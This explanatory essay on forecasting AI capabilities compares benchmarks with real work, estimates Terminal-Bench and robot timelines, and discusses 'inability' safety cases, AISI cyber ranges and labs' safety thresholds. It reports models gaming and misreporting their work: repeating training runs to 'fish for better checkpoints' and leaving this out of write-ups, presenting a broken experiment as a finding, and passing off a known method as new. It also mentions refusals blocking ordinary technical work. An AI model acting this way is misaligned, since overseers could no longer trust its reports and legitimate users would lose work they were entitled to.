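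AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, puts some of that difficulty back. Models work on projects that would take several weeks, and must find what they need among thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, met every marking criterion on only 3% of tasks. The same model scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. On 31 of the 91 AA-Briefcase tasks, no model met even half of the criteria. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could find only by combining several sources.

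The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 paid freelance projects worth an average of $600 each, in fields such as architecture, video editing, graphic design and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. In the first results, reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025), Manus, an agent built on other companies' models, had the highest rate at 2.5%, or six projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest at 0.8%, or two projects.

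GPT-5 matched or beat the professionals on 38.8% of GDPval tasks but on only 1.7% of the freelance projects. The gap is 3.6 log-odds units, or about 20 months of progress at OSWorld's pace, far more than the three to six months that contamination typically accounts for. Part of the gap comes from the subject matter, because many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, sound and video, which language models handle worse than documents.

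Results from other tests of whole assignments fall in between. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley collected real assignments from working professionals to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. The agents completed about one in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*.

Benchmark scores also depend on the grader. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with AI, the AI judge ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its true score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D model in the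 right software and inspecting it, which current agents do badly. Many benchmarks of professional work rely on AI judges, and their scores may be too high for the same reason.

### Models doing a research group's work

Epoch AI has tried the most direct check, which is to give models its own staff's work. In February, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand some of his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger trial in October with 11 tasks and six models. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other's work.

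In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. The researchers warn that this does not mean models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier criteria. The researchers would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, for example, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a graph too cluttered to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style to work from.

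In November, Hong reported a second round with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

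Two models with nearly the same index score differed by 17 points, which is a reason not to use such an index to predict which model can do a particular job. Users seem to have noticed the difference too. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi says that feedback on the model was mostly negative. He finds it excellent at very hard problems, poor at working out what the user wants, and good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

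The finding that no model passed any task understates what models can do. Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and that work is now partly automated. If the trial drops each task that models master, they will fail all the remaining tasks however good they become. A fairer count would keep the chart task and record one success.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial learning from text. The standard for comparison was SDPO, a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

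Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and counting only the legitimate part of the method. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's omitted them.

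Among newer models, contamination could look like invention. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without mentioning that the method already existed. Fable 5.1 could also recall the paper, but it gave up on building the method after several bad results. None of the models matched the original, even when Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the full text, so the models also had trouble carrying out a known idea.

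The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, since Owen and Bye chose a single method, SDPO, because it had worked. Most research ideas fail, and a human team with the same budget and no internet access might also have found nothing as good.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions to keep them from relying on memory. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. As in Epoch AI's trials, though, the agents could build and run things but could not reliably judge what the results were worth.

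### Results that no test set contained

Mathematics in 2026 provides the strongest evidence that rising scores reflect real ability. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how primes are spread out. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every logical step. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

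None of the three biases can account for a result like this. The problem was unsolved, so the model could not have memorised the answer, and no developer could have trained it on the problem's format. The task was also real mathematical work, since proving theorems is a large part of what mathematicians do. A Lean proof also avoids generous grading, because a program checks the logic regardless of how confident the write-up sounds. People only have to check that the formal statement matches the hypothesis.

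A single famous theorem could still be a lucky pick from many attempts, so the number of failures matters. OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, to the model that had solved several hundred open problems by October. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Mathematicians had left these problems unsolved, so a 91% failure rate is less bad than it would be on a benchmark.

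The rising FrontierMath scores also correctly indicated that models would soon do original mathematics, and dismissing them as test preparation would have been a serious mistake. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier in September, and the several hundred solutions followed within weeks.

Ordinary research work also shows signs of progress. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours speeding up a script that retrains a model. METR randomly assigned each person to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out about four months later. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up. Because the pilot measured people and models working together, it shows that models can become more useful on work they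 cannot finish alone. However, the task was to improve a single number, and models do best on tasks of that kind.

Customers' spending supports the same conclusion. AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was $30.4 billion, nearly double the median forecast of $16 billion in the 2025 survey. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. Starting from that figure, the 3.4-fold growth implied by the median forecast would have produced about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the miss, and the rest came from revenue growing 4.8 times in a year.

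The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Epoch AI thinks that most of the survey supports him and that revenue may be the exception. Revenue is an imprecise measure of usefulness, since companies may buy AI as an experiment or because their competitors do, and the total doesn't show which abilities customers paid for. But businesses rarely increase their spending nearly fivefold on something that doesn't work, and a model that meets 65% of the criteria can be worth paying for if a person can fix the rest quickly.

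### How fast scores on real work are rising

The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% about eight months later. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 automated 38 projects, or 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covers only the 218 projects that judges could assess before the US government restricted access to the model.

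Log-odds allow a comparison with benchmarks that started from different levels:

| Measure | Earlier record | Later record | Log-odds gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (mid-2026) | 3.0 |
| GDPval | 48% (September 2025) | 83% (March 2026) | About 3.5 |
| OpenAI's own research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | 1.8 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% (end of 2024) | 72.6% (end of 2025) | 2.1 |
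| FrontierMath | 2% (November 2024) | 98% (September 2026) | About 4.2 |

On this scale, scores on real work are rising about as fast as scores on benchmarks. They are low mainly because they started low.

The newest GDPval result is harder to place on the scale. OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor, which came out about two and a half months earlier. That is a pace of a little over one unit a year if the predecessor scored 50%, and nearly three if it scored 85%.

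Comparing the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects with OSWorld can help show whether the lag behind benchmarks is shrinking, since both require an agent to finish whole tasks on a computer. OSWorld's record score passed 16% in about July 2024, judging by the scores on either side of that date, and the Remote Labor Index reached the same level about two years later. OSWorld reached 90% in August 2026. If the Remote Labor Index keeps gaining 3.0 units a year, it will reach 90% around October 2027, and the lag will have shrunk to 14 months.

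That projection is uncertain because the first record is based on six successful projects out of 240. If the two records are treated as independent samples, the 95% range for the yearly gain is roughly 1.7 to 4.3 units. At the slow end, the lag would grow slightly, to about 26 months, and at the fast end it would shrink to nine months. The later models also had better supporting software, which let them operate graphical programs directly, and that improvement may not repeat. The lag on freelance work is probably shrinking, but the data are also consistent with a stable lag.

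The lag also differs between kinds of work. In mathematics it was a few weeks, because a program can check a proof and the benchmark problems resemble the actual work. Research judgement is at the other end of the range, and there are too few measurements to estimate a rate of progress. On Epoch AI's staff tasks, models went from complete failure in February to meeting 65% of the criteria in October and 82% in November, but the tasks changed between the first two rounds, and a new model can gain many points by meeting the easier criteria. Nobody has yet run the same set of research tasks, with the same human markers, on several generations of models.

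## Combining the evidence into a probability for one missing capability

Someone who needs a probability for one particular missing capability can build it in six steps.

1. Write the capability as a test with a threshold, a deadline and a named source for the result. Nobody can score "AI will be good with computers".
2. Choose past cases that resemble this one, preferably before looking at how they turned out, and take their base rate.
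3. Adjust the rate for what is known about this gap. A long history of failure lowers it, and a foothold, cheap automatic grading or heavy commercial interest raises it. Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so doubling or halving the hazard rate is about as far as the evidence allows.
4. If two or more comparable scores exist, extrapolate them in log-odds and rely mainly on that, with a generous margin for the pace being wrong.
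5. If the question is about real work, allow for the lag between test scores and work.
6. Write down the forecast, the reasons for it and the circumstances that would void it.

### A digital task with a foothold

Terminal-Bench tests whether an AI agent can do technical jobs by typing commands into a computer, in fields from software and science to security and media. A program checks each result. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company runs each task three times and counts the share of attempts that pass. In late November 2026, its *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first at 67.2%, or 133 successes in 198 attempts. A score of 80% would require 159 successes.

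The forecast could then be that, by 30 June 2027, Artificial Analysis will list a model with at least 80% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 or a later version whose number also begins with 4. It has to include later versions because the benchmark keeps changing, and Artificial Analysis already lists version 4.1. The first digit of the version number changes when models have to attempt the tasks again, and the second when only the marking has changed. The maintainers also remove tasks that every current model solves every time, so a forecast about "Terminal-Bench" in general might never come true, however good the models became.

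The source of a score matters too. AnotherWrapper's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), a page that compares models' scores and prices, listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 70.6% on 24 November.

The 52 company-reported benchmarks gave a base rate hazard of 0.59 a year, which implies a 29% chance over the seven months to the deadline. Every adjustment raises this estimate, because the best models already pass two-thirds of the attempts, a program grades the attempts, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that help pay for the leaderboard runs. Doubling the hazard to account for these factors gives 50%.

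A narrower class fits better: the five benchmarks discussed earlier whose best score was at some point between 60% and 75%. These are GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld, GDPval and ARC-AGI-3 on its standard harness. GDPval and ARC-AGI-3 passed 80% about three months later, and OSWorld almost certainly did so within seven months. GPQA Diamond took nine months and SWE-bench Verified about eleven. The rate within seven months is therefore three out of five, or 60%, though all five benchmarks are famous and were listed after their outcomes were known.

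Merrill and Shaw (2025) reported a record of 43.2% on Terminal-Bench in May 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on version 2.1, according to the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. That is a gain of about 2.0 log-odds units a year, close to OSWorld's 2.1. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, and the newer set was probably harder, in which case the real pace was faster.

A more recent pair of scores, from Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0, gives no usable pace of progress because the benchmark changed between versions. The record appears to have doubled in a few months, from the 34.4% that the best model scored when version 3.0 came out earlier this year. But for version 4.0 the maintainers removed eight of the 74 tasks, repaired 19 and gave agents the same eight-hour limit on every task. Removing the eight tasks can explain about one percentage point of the rise. If the old model had failed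 all 19 faulty tasks and would have passed them once repaired, the repairs would explain nearly 30 more.

Going from 67.2% to 80% takes 0.67 log-odds units. At 2.0 units a year, models would get there around the end of March. They would miss the June deadline only if they gained less than 1.14 units a year. If the pace has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 1.0 and 4.0 units a year, which roughly covers the paces measured on other benchmarks, the chance of reaching 80% in time is 79%. Starting from 70.6% instead, the chance is 89%.

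| Basis of the forecast | Chance of 80% by 30 June 2027 |
|---|---|
| 52 company-reported benchmarks | 29% |
| The same, with the hazard doubled | 50% |
| Five benchmarks that started between 60% and 75% | 60% |
| Log-odds trend from 67.2% | 79% |
| Log-odds trend from 70.6% | 89% |

The trend deserves most of the weight, but not all of it, because many of the remaining errors on version 4.0 are refusals. A model may well be able to do a task it refuses, so refusals could hold scores below what models can actually do. Giving the trend from 67.2% three-quarters of the weight and the five benchmarks the rest produces a probability of 74%.

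That figure is for the benchmark. Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent will complete 80% of the company's own terminal jobs by the same date, and those jobs are one log-odds unit harder than the benchmark's. An agent that scores 67% on the benchmark would complete 43% of them, and the trend's probability of reaching 80% would fall from 79% to 30%. It would fall to 12% if the difference were two units, and to 3% if it were the 3.6 units that separated GPT-5's scores on GDPval and on freelance projects. Terminal work involves far less video and 3D modelling than those projects did, so one or two units seems more plausible. Even so, this adjustment changes the answer more than the choice between the last three rows of the table does, and it has less data behind it than any other step.

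Writing the forecast down lets anyone revise it consistently. If the best score is still 67.2% at the end of March, the chance drops to about a third, and lower still if the forecaster concludes that progress has slowed. On 30 June the Brier score will be 0.07 if a model has reached 80% and 0.55 if none has. A forecaster who had stopped at the base rate of 29% would get 0.50 in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

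### A physical task near zero

A household example is the forecast that, by the end of 2028, a robot with no remote operator will clear up after a family meal in at least eight out of ten homes it has never entered before, without breaking anything, as judged by independent observers. Nobody runs this test, but it is sensible to start by assuming that today's robots would score close to zero.

There is no trend to extrapolate. The nearest thing to a score is the 26% that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which was for simulated housework with partial credit. At OSWorld's pace, 26% would become 80% in a little over a year, but robots practise far more slowly than software agents. So the forecast depends almost entirely on the reference class:

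| Reference class | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 52 company-reported benchmarks | 70% |
| Ten well-known benchmarks | 50% |
| Unknown hazard, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 | 34% |
| Driverless cars, which took 16 years to reach the public | 12% |
| Unknown hazard, counting from Simon's 1965 prediction | 3% |
| The four slowest cases described earlier | 2% |

The last row covers driverless cars, radiology as a job, adversarial images and household robots. These gaps have been open for about 100 years in total, and one has closed, which gives a hazard of 0.01 a year.

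The upper two rows are easy to reject, since a program can mark nearly all of those benchmarks, while a robot's attempt at a kitchen takes an evening and a human judge. The other rows are harder to choose between. The age of the gap and the lack of a foothold favour the low figures, but the money now going into home robots is a reason to think that progress before 2022 is a poor guide to the next two years. Giving half the weight to driverless cars and a quarter each to the 2022 count and the four slow cases produces 15%. Someone with more confidence in the recent investment could defend 30%, and someone with less could defend 5%.

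The odds in the highest row are about 20 times those in the lowest for Terminal-Bench and more than 100 times for the kitchen. Reporting the whole range with the 15% is more honest than giving the 15% alone.

The kitchen forecast needs almost no discount for the gap between test results and real work, because the test takes place in real homes. The use of real homes is also why nobody has run the test, since ten unfamiliar kitchens cost far more to arrange than ten thousand exam questions.

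### How long a finding of "cannot" lasts

Developers and governments also use this kind of evidence to decide how much protection a model needs, since a model that cannot do something dangerous needs less protection against being used for that purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a template for such "inability" arguments in November 2024, according to its own list of its work. The template covers cyberattacks and forms part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

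Such a finding describes one model on one day, but a policy that relies on it usually assumes that it will hold for a while, and for models in general. At the hazard of 0.46 a year used earlier, the chance that some model has gained the ability is 10% after twelve weeks and 14% after four months (1 − e^(−0.46/3)). If a safety case relies on five such findings and they lapse independently, the chance that at least one has lapsed after four months is 54%. Shared causes would lower that figure.

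A finding that a model lacks a capability can also be wrong from the start. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network but failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. AISI noted that the model had got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. Its scores were also still rising when it reached AISI's computing limit, which suggested that more computing would have raised them further. A later version solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

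AISI then built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two had. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6 Astra, released about two months after Sol, solved it in every run it completed (eleven, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*), and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve of its runs.

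There are reasons to discount the result. The models' safeguards against cyberattacks were off, no human defenders were at work, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But these conditions don't explain the difference between Sol and Astra. Sol's failure was an outdated guide to what models could do within about two months, and a hazard of 0.46 a year gives only a 7% chance of a change that soon. One striking case can't show that 0.46 is too low, especially since people hear about findings that are overturned and seldom about those that hold.

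AISI's forecasts are better evidence that the probability is too low for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models beat that as well. At the revised rate, an ability two doublings away would take a little over nine months to arrive instead of sixteen.

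Some inabilities have lasted. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. On the company's tests of evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, while on vulnerability research the score rose from 85% to 100%. Models can evidently gain two skills in the same field at very different rates, so a safety case should estimate separately how long each inability will last.

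### When tests stop setting an upper limit

An argument that a model lacks a capability needs a test that the model fails. In April 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, argued that fixed benchmarks were ceasing to provide such tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed over 80% of the tasks in METR's time-horizon suite, leaving perhaps a dozen that could show what it could not do. The researcher expected that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark built in 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in the best models.

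Having two people attempt each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time, which the researcher priced at over a million dollars. Time is a harder problem than money, because models improve while designers work. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying "it was solved the first time we used it". At a hazard of 0.46 per year, a test aimed just beyond today's best models has a 17% chance of becoming too easy during five months of construction.

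The researcher considered other ways to set a limit, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous work, expert forecasts, and outside auditors with access to company data. The trials take months, the experts may know little about the newest models, and the auditors need the public's trust. One reader suggested testing models on unsolved research problems, and others preferred real tasks that need doing anyway. An unsolved problem loses much of its value as a test once somebody publishes the solution, though several models can attempt it before then.

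This argument is strongest for fixed tests on which models already have some success. Models still fail at many problems in FrontierMath Erdős and many freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But failing at 3D design doesn't show that models can't hack, so hard tests help only if some of them measure the dangerous ability in question.

Anthropic had already faced the problem in February with Opus 4.6, which had exhausted the tests the company used to show that earlier models fell below one of its safety levels. So the company asked sixteen of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and they said it could not.

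METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and earlier METR research had shown that people's answers to such questions tend to be badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field after its release.

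Anthropic could not have used that second reason when deciding whether to release the model, because it became available only later. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the company's case relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including the survey.

### Counting a threshold as met in advance

OpenAI took a different approach in August, before it released Astra. It had rated earlier models, including Sol, below the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model at that level can, roughly, attack many well-protected systems without human help. After early tests of Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule that level out. It acted because it was unsure whether Astra lacked this ability, without waiting for the proof of danger that an inability argument would have required.

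Anthropic went further on 10 November, when it announced in a filing to sell shares that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold requires progress to run at twice the pace it would otherwise have had, with AI plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the increase. The policy applies if the company will "observe or expect" the doubling, and Anthropic based its announcement on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the filing's wording changed over three versions. The first, from October, warned that the company might notice an acceleration only after it had happened. A week later Anthropic added that this had already occurred.

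The day before the announcement, the company published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the threshold. This is compatible with the announcement, which concerned the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

Waiting for proof would have been difficult in any case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold, a speed-up of 2, by mid-July. Zinner reports that METR derived a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private figures, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. METR's later estimate for October was about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, according to thezvi. With a range that wide, a company that waited until it was sure the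 figure was above 2 might wait until the true figure was 3 or more. Forecasts had not been a safe substitute either. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, thezvi notes.

### The case against acting on expected abilities

Precautions have a cost, and most forecasts that a new ability will appear within a few months are wrong. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the chance of needing it is greater than C/L. At a 14% chance, the loss has to be more than about seven times the cost. A serious cyberattack on a hospital system may easily cause a loss that large, but slightly better marketing advice than expected doesn't. Safeguards also obstruct legitimate users, and refusals on Terminal-Bench show that this already happens in ordinary technical work.

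If a developer takes precautions against a hundred capabilities that models lack, each with an independent 37% chance of arriving within a year, about 63 of those precautions will be unneeded that year. Unneeded precautions can do harm. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Hinton advised, they would now be short of doctors. A company that repeatedly prepares for capabilities that do not arrive may also be ignored when one does.

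The most serious objection is that an expectation can be impossible to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zinner points out that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies that the redactions do make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster.

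His reason is a fair one for hiding the causes but a much weaker one for hiding the forecast. Anthropic could publish a single number with a probability attached, such as the score it expects its best model to reach on the Epoch Capabilities Index by June. If even that would reveal too much, it could give the forecast to METR, which has already seen the private data, and let METR publish it once the date has passed. Investors as well as safety researchers have an interest in this, because a company selling shares has an obvious motive to describe its progress as fast.

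False alarms also do less harm when a precaution is easy to reverse. Extra monitoring of a model's use can end on a set date unless new tests justify extending it. Published model weights cannot be taken back, so a developer deciding whether to release them should consider the chance that a missing capability appears over several years. At a hazard of 0.46 per year, that chance is 75% after three years.
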